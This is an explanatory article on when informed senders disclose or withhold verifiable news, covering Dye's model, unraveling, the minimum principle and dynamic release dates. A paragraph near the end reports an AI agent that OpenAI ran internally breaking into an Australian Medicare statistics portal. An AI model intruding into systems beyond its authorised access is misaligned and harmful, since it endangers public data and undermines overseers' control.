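# Timing of voluntary disclosure when information arrives at uncertain times

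## Why silence is possible when nobody knows whether the sender is informed

Voluntary disclosure is the release of private information by someone who is free to withhold it. Economists and accounting researchers have studied it since around 1980, mostly with company managers and investors in mind. One branch of this work studies timing. In this setting, a person learns something at a moment nobody else can observe, can prove it from then on, and must decide when to reveal it.

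Investors in a drug company may know that it is running a clinical trial but not whether its managers have received the results. Suppose the results have arrived and show that the drug does not work. If the managers announce this, the share price falls at once. If they stay silent, investors see the same thing they would see if the trial were still under way. Some investors may grow suspicious, but they have to allow for the possibility that there is nothing to announce. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give pharmaceutical research as a natural case for this theory because its results are verifiable, matter a great deal to the firm's value and arrive at unknown times.

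The managers are the sender, who may hold private information and decides whether and when to reveal it. The investors are the receiver, who forms beliefs from what the sender discloses and from silence. The trial results are verifiable information, which the sender can withhold but cannot fake. The arrival time is when the sender becomes informed, and the receiver does not observe it. Managers who have the results can prove it by showing them, but they have no way to prove that they don't have them.

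### Unraveling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a case where everyone knows that the sender is informed. A seller offers closed boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples, and buyers know that he knows the number in each box. He may be as vague as he likes but may not lie. If the label promises at least six apples, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty.

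Smith illustrates the reasoning with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and who can each show or hide their average. Suppose that only those above 3.8 show theirs. The others average 2.9, so an onlooker will estimate a silent student's average at 2.9. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then does better by disclosing, and once they do, the silent students average only 2.45. Students between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose next, the silent average drops to 2.225, and the process continues down to 2.0. Each round occurs because the best member of the silent group is above the group's average and so gains by disclosing. This chain of reasoning, by which every sender known to be informed ends up disclosing, is called unraveling. (A sender with the very worst value is indifferent between silence and disclosure.)

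Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without reasoning in rounds. His salesman holds several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but misreport none. Because the salesman can always disclose everything, whatever he chooses to report must leave the buyer's estimate at least as high as the truth. A rational buyer's estimates are also correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high, and the buyer's estimate is right every time. This doesn't require the seller to have a track record with the buyer; Grossman stresses that his consumers have never dealt with the seller before and infer quality only from what a seller of each quality would find it profitable to say.

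Milgrom also pointed out a weakness in the argument, which assumes that the buyer can check both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." He suggested that a promising way to drop that assumption would be to make the number of pieces of data random and impossible to verify, but he did not pursue it.

### The step that fails

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, reached the same idea by asking why managers often withhold information, such as forecasts of annual earnings, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. If disclosure costs nothing, unraveling should lead managers to reveal it. One of Dye's answers was that investors are unsure whether the manager has any such information. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed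 the model further. Investors who hear nothing cannot tell a manager who knows nothing from one with bad news, so only part of the news comes out.

Running the rounds again with simpler numbers shows where the chain breaks. The sender's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the sender is informed with probability p. The silence value is the receiver's estimate of the sender's value after hearing nothing. If nobody discloses, the silence value is 0.5, so informed senders with values above 0.5 disclose. When p is 1, the silence value then falls to 0.25, to 0.125 in the next round, and on towards zero. When p is 0.5, it falls to 0.417, then to 0.414, and hardly moves after that.

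If everyone is known to be informed, the silent group contains only people with something to hide, and the one with the highest value always has a reason to disclose. Uncertainty adds people who know nothing to the group. They would like to be told apart from the concealers but have no way to show that they are uninformed. Their values average 0.5, which raises the average of the silent group. Eventually the best remaining concealer, with a value of 0.41, say, is below that average and would lose by disclosing.

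### Working out the threshold

The general solution takes only a few lines. An informed sender who stays silent gets the silence value, which is the same whatever the sender knows. An informed sender who discloses gets the true value v. So the sender discloses if v is at least the silence value, and there must be a disclosure threshold, a value x above which informed senders disclose and below which they do not. Given a threshold x, the silence value is a weighted average over the uninformed and the concealers:

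h(x) = [(1 − p) · E(v) + p · Pr(v < x) · E(v | v < x)] / [(1 − p) + p · Pr(v < x)]

Here E(v) is the average value and E(v | v < x) is the average among values below x. In equilibrium, the threshold senders use must equal the silence value that results from it, so x is a fixed point of h, meaning x = h(x).

With values uniform on 0 to 1, the average is 1/2, the probability of falling below x is x, and the average below x is x/2. The condition becomes

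x = [(1 − p)/2 + p·x²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·x]

and clearing the fraction leaves p·x² + 2(1 − p)·x − (1 − p) = 0. The positive root is x = s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of 1 − p. Two other quantities come out neatly in this example. The overall probability of silence equals s, and the fraction of silent senders who are hiding something equals 1 − s.

| Probability p of being informed | Threshold and silence value | Probability of silence | Silent senders who are concealing |
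|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.707 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 0.316 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 90% |

In the last row, the receiver is 99% sure in advance that the sender will be informed, and nine out of ten silent senders are concealing bad news. Even so, informed senders hide the worst 9% of values. The other tenth of silent senders know nothing and have an average value of 0.5, so they account for more than half of the silence value of 0.091.

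The range of values that senders disclose widens down the table, and unraveling is the limit as p approaches 1. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) highlights that senders in Dye's model become less selective as they become more likely to have evidence. If that probability rises over time, as it would in a trial that must eventually finish, the threshold falls over time.

Being able to hide bad news does not make senders better off on average. At p = 0.5, receivers value a silent sender at 0.414, whether the sender is hiding a value of 0.1 or is uninformed and has an expected value of 0.5. The gains of senders who hide bad news exactly equal the losses of uninformed senders, so the average payoff equals the average value. In *Disclosing a Random Walk*, Kremer, Schreiber and Skrzypacz (2024) derive this result for any distribution.

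The same accounting shows that there is only one equilibrium, as Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) argue in *Random Disclosure Costs*. Suppose two different silence values could both be equilibria. An informed sender gets the larger of the silence value and the true value, and an uninformed sender gets the silence value. The higher silence value would therefore leave some senders better off and none worse off, raising the average payoff. But the average payoff has to equal the average value in both cases, so the two silence values can't both be equilibria.

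For other distributions Smith rearranges the fixed-point condition into a form that is easier to read. Write μ for the average value and F(t) for the probability that the value is below t. Then the threshold x solves

(1 − p) · (μ − x) = p · ∫ F(t) dt. The integral runs from the lowest possible value to x.

The left side shrinks as x rises and reaches zero at μ, while the right side starts at zero and grows, so they cross once, below μ. An informed sender therefore withholds only below-average news. The threshold also falls when the possible values are more spread out around the same mean. If values run from −0.5 to 1.5 instead of from 0 to 1, the mean is still 0.5, but at p = 0.5 the threshold drops from 0.414 to 0.328, because a receiver who thinks very bad values are possible infers a lower value from silence. The probability of disclosure is the same in both cases, since the threshold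 cuts off the same fraction of the distribution.

### The minimum principle

Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2010), in *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements*, describe the same threshold in another way. Each rule that an informed sender might follow, sensible or not, implies a value that a receiver who knew the rule should expect after silence. The equilibrium rule gives the lowest such value. This is the minimum principle, and Kremer and colleagues credit Edwige Cheynel with finding it independently in 2009.

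At p = 0.5, the equilibrium threshold and the silence value are both 0.414, and no other disclosure rule gives a lower silence value. If informed senders used a threshold of 0.3 instead, the silent group would lose those with values between 0.3 and 0.414, which are below the group's average, and the silence value would rise to 0.419. With a threshold of 0.6, the group would gain informed senders with values between 0.414 and 0.6, which are above its average, and the silence value would rise to 0.425. If informed senders followed a rule with no single threshold, hiding values below 0.3 and also values between 0.7 and 0.8, the silence value would be 0.443. It would be 0.5 if they disclosed everything, and also if they disclosed nothing.

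The general proof uses the same argument. At the fixed point, the marginal concealer's value equals the average value of the silent group. Any other rule either adds people who are above that average or removes people who are below it, and both changes raise the average. An average-cost curve has its lowest point where marginal cost crosses it for the same reason.

The receiver is pessimistic about which disclosure rule the sender follows, but still gives full weight to the chance that the sender knows nothing. The silence value at p = 0.5 is therefore 0.414, above the worst possible value of 0. It falls to 0 only when that chance disappears, and the principle then reduces to unraveling. The receiver needs only to draw correct inferences from the sender's incentives, not to be suspicious by temperament. Laboratory experiments have examined whether real people draw these inferences.

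Acharya and colleagues prove the principle in a somewhat richer setting than Dye's. First, they allow some news to become public even when the sender would rather conceal it. Let q be the probability that an informed sender can keep the news private. The threshold then depends on pq/(1 − p), the ratio of potential concealers to uninformed senders. In the uniform example with p = 0.9, the threshold is 0.240 when all news can stay private and 0.299 when half of it would come out anyway. It rises because a receiver who has heard nothing can rule out the cases that would have become public. Silence is then weaker evidence of bad news, so senders who have a choice conceal more of it. Second, they let uninformed senders differ in average value from the potential concealers, as long as the uninformed are not worse. Over several dates such a difference is unavoidable, because senders with good news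 disclose early, which lowers the average among the potential concealers who remain.

### What the model takes for granted

The static model rests on five assumptions, and changing any one of them can change who stays silent and for how long.

The sender either has the one piece of news or does not, and never has to choose which of two findings to show first. The value the news describes is also fixed, so a result the sender holds back today is worth the same tomorrow. This does not fit a company whose prospects shift from month to month well, since better news might replace bad news.

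The sender cannot lie. Grossman defends this assumption with an argument that goes beyond laws against fraud. If checking a claim afterwards costs nothing, an honest seller would guarantee it, so buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. This defence is weaker when checking is more expensive. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best in the world.

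The sender cares only about raising the receiver's estimate. Smith doubts that this holds for managers, who often disclose bad news. They may want a reputation for being forthcoming or fear a lawsuit if they withhold news of a loss.

Finally, the model assumes that disclosing costs nothing. Dropping this assumption gives the main rival explanation of silence, which Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia developed in the early 1980s. If disclosure is costly, because the sender must pay an auditor or because competitors will also read the report, a sender with poor news will stay silent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) still divides the reasons why unraveling fails into these two: disclosure is costly, or silence looks like ignorance. The two explanations differ in what silence reveals. In the uniform example with p = 1 and a disclosure cost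 of 0.1, senders with values below 0.2 stay silent and the receiver knows that each of them is withholding something, whereas in Dye's model the receiver never knows this about any particular sender.

The best explanation for silence depends on the case. Smith points out that managers who black out passages in a contract know what the passages contain, so disclosure costs explain their silence better than uncertainty about whether they are informed. He thinks that uncertainty does suit clinical trials. He is less sure that it suits earnings forecasts, a common application of these models, because it is hard to imagine a firm with no worthwhile information about its own earnings.

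Bertomeu and colleagues combine the two explanations in one model, in which disclosure costs vary across senders and each sender alone knows its own cost. If the cost is always zero, the model yields unraveling. If it is one fixed positive number, the model becomes that of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If it is either zero or infinite, the model becomes Dye's, because having no information to disclose is equivalent to facing an infinite cost of disclosure. In all these cases, the silence value P solves P = E(v | v < P + c), where c is the random cost.

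Once costs are positive, the wider model can have several equilibria, and Bertomeu and colleagues work through an example with three. They argue that senders and receivers would settle on the one with the highest silence value, which they call a "maximum" principle. This is consistent with the minimum principle, which compares all possible disclosure rules in a game with only one equilibrium. They also show that unraveling can return even in Dye's setting if uninformed senders can publicly burn money. An uninformed sender spends an amount equal to the average value, which no sender with worse news would gain by copying, and the receiver then believes that the sender is uninformed. In the uniform example, that sender would spend 0.5 to be valued at 0.5 and end up with nothing, compared with 0.414 for staying silent at p = 0.5. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that senders would settle on such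 an arrangement.

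## How long bad news is held back

Dye's model has a single date, so it can show which news a sender conceals but not for how long. Acharya and colleagues let the sender become informed at a random time and disclose at any time after that. At every moment, the sender is better off the higher the receiver's current estimate of the value is. They write p(t) for the probability that the sender is informed by time t, and assume that it never falls and approaches 1, so every sender eventually learns the news. The value stays fixed (a later section lets it change), and in the simplest version nobody expects outside news while the sender waits.

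### Why the threshold falls

In Proposition 5 of Acharya and colleagues, the disclosure threshold at each date is the one from the static model, with p(t) in place of p. Since p(t) rises, the threshold falls. The sender immediately discloses news that arrives above the current threshold and holds back any other news until the threshold has fallen to its level.

The static formula still holds at each date, even though the silent group depends on who has already disclosed, because the threshold only moves down. A sender who learned a value of 0.45 on the second day may have kept quiet then, but must have disclosed by the time the threshold fell below 0.45. So the informed senders who are still silent today are exactly those with values below today's threshold, whatever the earlier thresholds were. The receiver therefore faces the same mixture of ignorant and concealing senders as in a one-date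 model with probability p(t), and draws the same conclusion from silence.

Acharya and colleagues state the result for a firm that starts out just after public news. Bad public news lowers both the threshold and the likely values, and under their assumptions the two effects cancel. If a rival's failed trial lowers every possible value by 0.2, it also lowers the threshold by 0.2 at every date, so the chance of disclosure in any given week stays the same.

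### Release dates in the uniform example

Take values uniform on 0 to 1 again, and let news arrive at a constant rate m per day. The probability that a sender is still uninformed at time t is exp(−mt), and the average arrival time is 1/m days. The static threshold was s/(1 + s), where s is the square root of the probability of being uninformed. That square root is now exp(−mt/2), so

threshold at time t = exp(−mt/2) / (1 + exp(−mt/2)) = 1 / (1 + exp(mt/2))

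The other two static results carry over in the same way. The probability that the sender has said nothing by time t was s, so it is exp(−mt/2). The share of silent senders who are informed was 1 − s, so it is 1 − exp(−mt/2). With an average arrival time of ten days (m = 0.1), the figures are:

| Day | Probability of being informed | Threshold and silence value | Probability of silence so far | Silent senders who are concealing |
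|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.500 | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 39% | 0.438 | 78% | 22% |
| 10 | 63% | 0.378 | 61% | 39% |
| 20 | 86% | 0.269 | 37% | 63% |
| 30 | 95% | 0.182 | 22% | 78% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.047 | 5% | 95% |

To find when a particular piece of bad news comes out, set the threshold equal to its value x and solve for t. From x = 1/(1 + exp(mt/2)) it follows that exp(mt/2) = (1 − x)/x, and therefore

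release date of value x = (2/m) · ln((1 − x)/x), for x below one half

| Value | Release date if news has already arrived | Senders with this value who are informed before that date | Average wait between learning and disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | day 8 | 56% | 2.6 days |
| 0.3 | day 17 | 82% | 8.8 days |
| 0.2 | day 28 | 94% | 18 days |
| 0.1 | day 44 | 99% | 34 days |
| 0.05 | day 59 | 99.7% | 49 days |

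(The average wait counts senders who learn the news after the release date as waiting zero days, since they disclose immediately.)

The release date depends only on the value of the news. Two firms that both hold news worth 0.2 will announce it on the same day, even if one has known for four weeks and the other for an afternoon. Firms also release very bad news much later than moderately bad news, because the formula depends on a logarithm that grows without limit as x approaches zero. Halving a small value delays its release by about 14 days.

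News here takes ten days to arrive on average, and senders hold back the bad half of it for an average of twenty more. The probability of silence falls as exp(−mt/2), exactly as it would if senders disclosed everything immediately and news took twenty days to arrive on average. An observer who recorded only the dates of announcements could not tell the two cases apart. The match is exact because the distribution is uniform, but the difficulty of detecting delay from dates alone is more general.

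On any day, some disclosures are fresh news that arrived above the threshold, and others are old news withheld until the threshold fell to its value. In this example, the share of disclosures that are fresh is twice the threshold. It is 76% on day 10, 40% when the threshold reaches 0.2, and 10% when it reaches 0.05. Voluntary disclosure never lowers the receiver's estimate. Fresh news raises it, and old news leaves it unchanged because the disclosed value equals what the receiver had already inferred from silence.

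The receiver's estimate therefore drifts down during silence and occasionally jumps up, and the two movements balance on average. On day 10, the chance of fresh news that beats the silence value is 3.8% per day, and the average jump is 0.31. Their product, 0.012, equals the silence value's daily loss. *The Kind of Silence* (2022) derives the same kind of equilibrium condition for managers who may receive new observations repeatedly. During silence, the market's downgrading offsets the chance that management could have announced something better. Acharya and colleagues use the pattern of downward drift and upward jumps to explain why returns on individual shares tend to be positively skewed, with large moves more often up than down. They expect the skew to vanish once investors are certain that the manager is informed.

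### The tail of the arrival process

These results don't require a constant arrival rate. The threshold depends only on p(t), the probability of being informed, so a piece of news comes out when p(t) reaches the level in the third column of the table above.

Suppose instead that the receiver knows the trial result will reach the sender within the next twenty days, with every day equally likely, so the average arrival time is still ten days. The sender then discloses a value of 0.4 on day 11, 0.2 on day 19 and 0.05 a little before day 20, compared with days 8, 28 and 59 under the constant rate. The delays under the constant rate are long because there is a small chance that an honest sender would still be waiting for the result after a month or two. With a firm deadline, the receiver knows that the sender has the result by day 20, so concealment ends by then. The deadline slightly delays disclosure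 of moderately bad news, because fewer senders are informed in the first week.

### Why the sender need not look ahead

Because disclosure is irreversible, a sender may gain by staying silent in case later news lifts the silence value above what disclosure would yield. The literature treats this gain as a real option, here called the option to wait. The option is worth nothing when no outside news is on the way, because the silence value can then only fall. If disclosing beats silence today, it will beat silence on every later day as well.

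A sender who learns a value of 0.2 on day 0 does best to disclose it on day 28. Until then, silence is worth more than 0.2, averaging 0.34. Waiting until day 40 would yield an average of only 0.16 over the extra twelve days, compared with 0.2 from disclosing. The best plan is to compare the value of silence with the value of disclosing each day, and disclose as soon as disclosure is no worse. Acharya and colleagues call this decision "myopic". The same rule applies to patient and impatient senders, and to a manager whose pay depends more heavily on the share price in some months than in others.

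The proof of Proposition 5 rules out a self-fulfilling delay, in which senders withhold fairly good news because they expect the silence value to recover, and it does recover because some silent senders have fairly good news. Suppose such a recovery took place, and consider the date at which the silence value peaks. Nobody has a reason to wait beyond that date, so senders disclose whenever their value exceeds the silence value, and the silence value must equal the static one for that date. But the static value declines over time, and by the minimum principle today's silence value is at least today's static value. The peak is therefore no higher than today's silence value, so senders gain nothing by waiting for it.

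The argument holds only if the silence value falls and the receiver judges a disclosed value the same way whenever it is disclosed. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) finds that senders still disclose as soon as disclosure benefits them, even if the underlying state changes over time, provided the evidence carries a verifiable date. Without such dates, the result generally fails.

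### Senders who never become informed

The assumption that p(t) approaches 1 guarantees that all news eventually comes out, because the threshold falls to the worst possible value. This is too strong in many cases, because a company may abandon a trial before it has results, or an inspector may never find the fault.

Suppose that one sender in ten never learns anything, while the rest become informed at the same constant rate as before. Then p(t) levels off at 0.9, and the threshold levels off at the static value for p = 0.9, which is 0.240. Senders with news below that never release it. News just above it takes much longer than before:

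| Value | Release date if all senders become informed | Release date if one in ten never does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | day 8 | day 10 |
| 0.3 | day 17 | day 24 |
| 0.25 | day 22 | day 44 |
| 0.2 | day 28 | never |

Even if only one sender in a hundred never becomes informed, values below 0.091 are never disclosed. The dynamic model therefore converges to the static one, and the complete long-run disclosure that Acharya and colleagues find requires every sender to become informed eventually. It seems safer to rely on their release dates for moderately bad news than for the worst news.

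### News that becomes public without the sender's choice

The parameter q, the chance that an informed sender can keep the news private, carries over from the static model. Acharya and colleagues list several reasons why a sender may lack that choice. The information may itself be public, or everyone may know that the sender has it (in which case unraveling forces disclosure), or hiding it may be too costly, perhaps for legal reasons. The ratio of potential concealers to uninformed senders now changes over time:

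ρ(t) = p(t) · q / (1 − p(t))

In the uniform example the threshold equals 1/(1 + √(1 + ρ)). With a constant arrival rate, ρ(t) is q · (exp(mt) − 1), and solving for the release date as before gives

release date of value x = (1/m) · ln(1 + (1 − 2x)/(q·x²))

With q = 1, this reduces to the earlier formula. With q = 0.5, senders who can conceal reveal a value of 0.4 on day 13 instead of day 8, 0.2 on day 34 instead of day 28, and 0.05 on day 66 instead of day 59. They wait longer because silence is less suspicious, but the receiver still learns sooner on average. Half of the senders with a value of 0.2 cannot conceal it, and their news is public on day 10 on average, so the average date for that value falls from day 28 to day 22.

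The model determines only once, when the news arrives, whether the sender can conceal it, so a sender who can conceal it then faces no later risk of exposure. Real leaks can happen at any time, and this continuing risk keeps removing concealers from the silent group. If each concealed piece of news had a constant chance of leaking, and leaks took five days on average while arrival took ten, the threshold in the uniform example would never fall below 0.414. The receiver would continue to think fairly well of a silent sender however long the silence lasted, and most of the bad news that reached the receiver would come through leaks.

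Acharya and colleagues also assume that the sender loses nothing by waiting, though they note that this is not always true. A firm that hides bad prospects may have to keep making investments it knows are poor, because cutting them would reveal the news. They cite Raghuram Rajan's work on banks, which can hide bad loans only by lending more to the borrowers who defaulted. Such losses would make every release date earlier. The threat of lawsuits over late disclosure would have the same effect, though the model includes it only roughly, through a lower q.

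### Late arrival, delay and permanent withholding

A receiver who has heard nothing for some time could be looking at any of three situations. In late arrival, the sender does not have the news yet. In delay by choice, the sender has it and will release it when silence stops paying. In permanent withholding, the sender has it and never will. The version of the example in which one sender in ten never becomes informed contains all three, along with senders who will never have anything to say:

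| Silent senders | Day 10 | Day 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet informed, but will be | 50% | 5% |
| Will never be informed | 15% | 29% |
| Informed and delaying | 14% | 4% |
| Informed and withholding for good | 21% | 62% |

On day 10, the most likely explanation for silence is that the news has not yet reached the sender. By day 40, the sender is very unlikely to be merely delaying, and a receiver still waiting for disclosure will in most cases never get it. Faster testing or searching gets the news to the sender sooner and also shortens delay, since p(t) rises sooner. It does not affect permanent withholding, which ends only if the sender's ignorance becomes less believable or the news gets out some other way.

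The categories can be hard to apply even when the documents are available. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws its timeline from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the breach to 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. If the company is treated as the sender, up to 54 days of the gap are late arrival, because OpenAI found the breach through a review of past training and evaluation runs. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that this review began only after another incident in July. The company knew about the breach for at least the last 29 days, but the timeline doesn't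 show why notification took that long. The company may have been checking its findings, been slow, or preferred to wait. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes only that it should have handled its response better.

Yahoo's silence about its 2014 data breach had much less to do with news arriving late. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2018), Yahoo's security team learned within days that hackers had stolen data on hundreds of millions of accounts, and told senior managers and lawyers. Investors heard of the breach in 2016, while Yahoo was selling its main business to Verizon. Until then, Yahoo's filings described data breaches only as a risk, much as a company with no breach would have. This looks like concealment in Dye's sense, though the SEC also faulted Yahoo for not investigating properly and for lacking procedures for getting such reports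 to the people who decide on disclosure. Yahoo neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Outsiders cannot tell whether Yahoo was delaying the news or would have withheld it for good had there been no sale. Most companies never suffer a breach on that scale, so p(t) for such news levels off far below 1, and under the model we would expect companies to withhold the worst cases permanently. Studies that measure delay only from disclosed events will miss these cases.

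## Waiting for outside news, and why bad announcements cluster

The release dates in the uniform example assume that nothing else happens while the sender waits. But a drug company with a trial result may know that a rival will soon publish results for a similar drug, and a retailer with a poor quarter knows when the government will release spending figures. Such news is public and relevant to the sender's own value. Acharya and colleagues ask whether this public news can make bad announcements cluster even if senders learn their own news at unrelated times.

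### When the public news comes first

Proposition 2 of the paper shows that if public news arrives before the sender has had any chance to act, the probability of disclosure is the same whether the news is good or bad. This is because bad news has two effects that cancel. When a rival's trial fails, investors mark down every firm in the field, including the silent ones, which lowers the threshold above which a firm gains by disclosing its own result. But the failure also lowers the likely values of that result.

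The proof writes the sender's value as

S = μ(Y) + σ(Y) · Z

where Y is the public news and Z is the part of the value that the public news does not reveal. Better news raises the average value μ(Y) and may also change the spread σ(Y). Z does not depend on Y, and neither does the chance that the sender is informed. Let z* be the static threshold for Z alone. Once the news is out, the threshold for S is μ(Y) + σ(Y) · z*, so S is above its threshold exactly when Z is above z*, and Y has dropped out of the comparison.

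For example, suppose Z follows a standard normal distribution and there are nine informed senders for every uninformed one. Then z* is −0.90, so whatever the public news, the threshold lies 0.90 standard deviations below the new average and 82% of informed senders disclose. In an earlier version of the paper, Acharya and colleagues explain that senders disclose when their news is good relative to what investors expect, and that public news moves both by the same amount.

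The cancellation is exact only if public news shifts or stretches the distribution of values without changing its shape. Libgober, Michaeli and Wiedman (2023), in *With a Grain of Salt*, study a case where the shape changes because the public news may be false. Their examples include a false statement in November 2022 that the drug maker Eli Lilly would give away its insulin. The statement cut the company's market value by an estimated $15 billion. In their main model, the public news either equals the sender's true value or is a random draw unrelated to it.

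If values are uniform on 0 to 1, the sender is informed half the time, and public news is true 30% of the time, the disclosure threshold without public news is 0.41. Solving Libgober and colleagues' model gives a threshold of 0.29 after public news of 0.1 and 0.50 after public news of 0.8. Bad news therefore makes a sender with a given value more willing to disclose, which is the effect they emphasise. However, averaged over the values an informed sender might hold, the chance of disclosure is 50% after the bad news and 65% after the good news, because when the good news is true, the sender's value is high enough to disclose.

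Using a two-period model in which public news arrives periodically, Menon (2020), in *Voluntary Disclosures When There Is an Option to Delay Disclosure*, also finds that informed managers are more likely to disclose immediately when public news is good, even though the threshold is then higher. So the lower threshold after bad news cannot by itself explain why bad announcements cluster, and when the two effects do not cancel, the result can be reversed. Acharya and colleagues get clustering by letting the sender act before the public news arrives.

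### The option to wait

Suppose a sender already has some news and knows that public news will arrive one period from now. If we take the receiver's estimates as given for now, disclosing yields 60 in every period, while silence yields 50 until the public news arrives. If the public news is good, which happens half the time, silence then yields 70. If it is bad, silence would yield less than 60, so the sender discloses and gets 60.

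In the first period, the sender gets 10 less by waiting than by disclosing at once. In each later period, waiting gives the sender 10 more if the public news is good and the same amount if it is bad, an average of 5 more. If the later phase lasts six periods, the sender can expect 440 in total from waiting and 420 from disclosing at once. The two totals are equal if the later phase lasts two periods, and waiting is better if it lasts longer.

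Waiting has this value because a silent sender can still disclose later, and disclosure is irreversible. Once the receiver has seen the evidence for 60, public news no longer affects the valuation, so a sender who discloses early gives up the chance of being valued at 70. That chance did not exist when the silence value could only fall.

In equilibrium the receiver's estimates depend on who is waiting. Acharya and colleagues first solve a version in which the sender learns the news at the start or not at all. If payoffs are proportional to the receiver's estimate, the threshold before the public news, x₀, satisfies

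x₀ = h(x₀) + α · E[max(x₁(Y) − x₀, 0)]

Here h(x₀) is the silence value before the public news and x₁(Y) is the silence value after it. The expectation is taken over the public news that a sender with value x₀ thinks possible. The sender puts weight α on the time after the news relative to the time before it. In the small example, the equation for a sender just willing to wait is 60 = 50 + 2 · 5.

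By Proposition 4, x₀ is higher than the silence value h(x₀), which is higher than the static threshold. Senders with values between h(x₀) and x₀ could raise the receiver's estimate today by disclosing, but they choose to wait. They improve the silent group, so by the minimum principle the silence value rises above its static level, and every sender gives up less by waiting.

Acharya and colleagues point out that caring too much about the short term has an ambiguous effect on disclosure timing in their model, although it is a common explanation for why managers delay bad news. A manager who puts little weight on the share price after the public news has a low α, and so discloses earlier.

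### How large the effect can be

For their numerical case, Acharya and colleagues take nine informed senders for every uninformed one and set α to 30. They describe this as a manager who is very likely to be informed a few days before the public news and could hide the information for many weeks. The sender's value and the public news are both normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Solving their equation for several correlations between the two gives:

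| Correlation of public news with the sender's value | Silence value before the news | Threshold before the news | Informed senders who disclose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 82% |
| 0.2 | −0.87 | −0.64 | 74% |
| 0.5 | −0.74 | −0.21 | 58% |
| 0.9 | −0.48 | 0.40 | 35% |
| 1 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 82% |

If public news has zero correlation with the sender's value, it can never raise the silence value, so the sender has no reason to wait for it. If the correlation is one, the news reveals the sender's value completely, so a sender with a poor value knows the news will be just as poor and also has no reason to wait. A sender benefits from waiting only if the public news might turn out better than the sender's own news and the receiver would still use it to judge a silent sender.

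In Dye's model, senders withhold only below-average news. At a correlation of 0.9, a sender whose value is 0.3 standard deviations above average also stays silent, hoping to be taken for a sender with an even higher value.

Libgober and colleagues find that the prospect of public news always discourages early disclosure, even when the news may be false. In their numerical example, the effect grows steadily as the news becomes more likely to be true, instead of rising and then falling. This is probably because they assume that investors set the share price only once, after the public news. Under that assumption, the sender loses nothing by staying silent before the news. When they add a share price before the news, there is more early disclosure, though still less than if no news were coming.

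### Bad news brings out what senders were holding

Theorem I shows that public news below a certain level prompts waiting senders to disclose immediately, and that they are more likely to do so the worse the news is. News above that level prompts no one to disclose. The next table follows informed senders in the numerical case with a correlation of 0.5. It gives public news in standard deviations from its average.

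| Public news | Disclosed before the news | Disclose right after it | Still silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 0 | 60% | 22% | 18% |
| +1 | 80% | 2% | 18% |
| +2 | 92% | 0% | 8% |

In the first three rows, 82% of informed senders have disclosed by the end, the same share as when the public news came first, so the news affects only the timing of disclosure. If the public news is bad, the sender's own value was probably low too, so the sender is likely to have been waiting. If it is good, the sender has probably already disclosed and has nothing left to release.

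After public news of −1, senders release only values between −1.28 and −0.21, so an observer would see a burst of below-average announcements just after a bad market report. In this example, some senders respond to any news less than 1.1 standard deviations above average, so the news need not be bad to prompt announcements. Average news prompts 22% of informed senders to disclose, about half as many as news of −1.

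With public news of +2, the silence value rises to 0.32. Senders with values between −0.21 and 0.32 disclosed early and would have done better to stay silent. Their early disclosure is also why the last row differs from the others. Averaged over all possible public news, 82.4% of informed senders eventually disclose, against 81.6% if no public news were expected. Expecting public news therefore delays disclosure substantially but slightly increases the share of informed senders who eventually disclose.

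Acharya and colleagues use the same pattern to predict how share prices move. A firm's share price does not react to the public news if the firm has already disclosed. Most firms have disclosed by then when the news turns out to be good, but more are still silent when it is bad, and their prices fall. Returns on the day of public news should therefore be skewed towards large falls, although returns on other days are skewed towards large rises. This could explain why market indices tend to have more large falls than large rises while individual shares show the opposite, and why US shares move together more closely when the market is falling. These facts have other possible explanations. Campbell and Hentschel, for example, proposed that jumps in market volatility push prices down by raising the return investors demand.

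The clustering also arises if investors assess a manager's ability by how far the firm outperforms its industry, rather than by the firm's absolute value. A manager who discloses a decent result may regret it if the industry turns out to have boomed, because the result then looks mediocre. Managers again have a reason to wait for the industry figures, and Acharya and colleagues expect them to disclose immediately if those figures are poor.

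### Quiet periods before a known date

So far the sender has learned the news at the start or not at all. If news can instead arrive at any time, senders choose each day whether to disclose or wait, until the public news comes out. As that date approaches, they have less to lose by waiting but just as much to gain.

In the small example, suppose the later phase lasts 30 days. A sender with a value of 60 loses 10 for each day of silence before the public news and can expect to gain 150 after it, so it is better off waiting once the news is less than 15 days away. A sender with a value of 65 loses 15 a day and can expect to gain 75, so it waits only in the last five days before the news.

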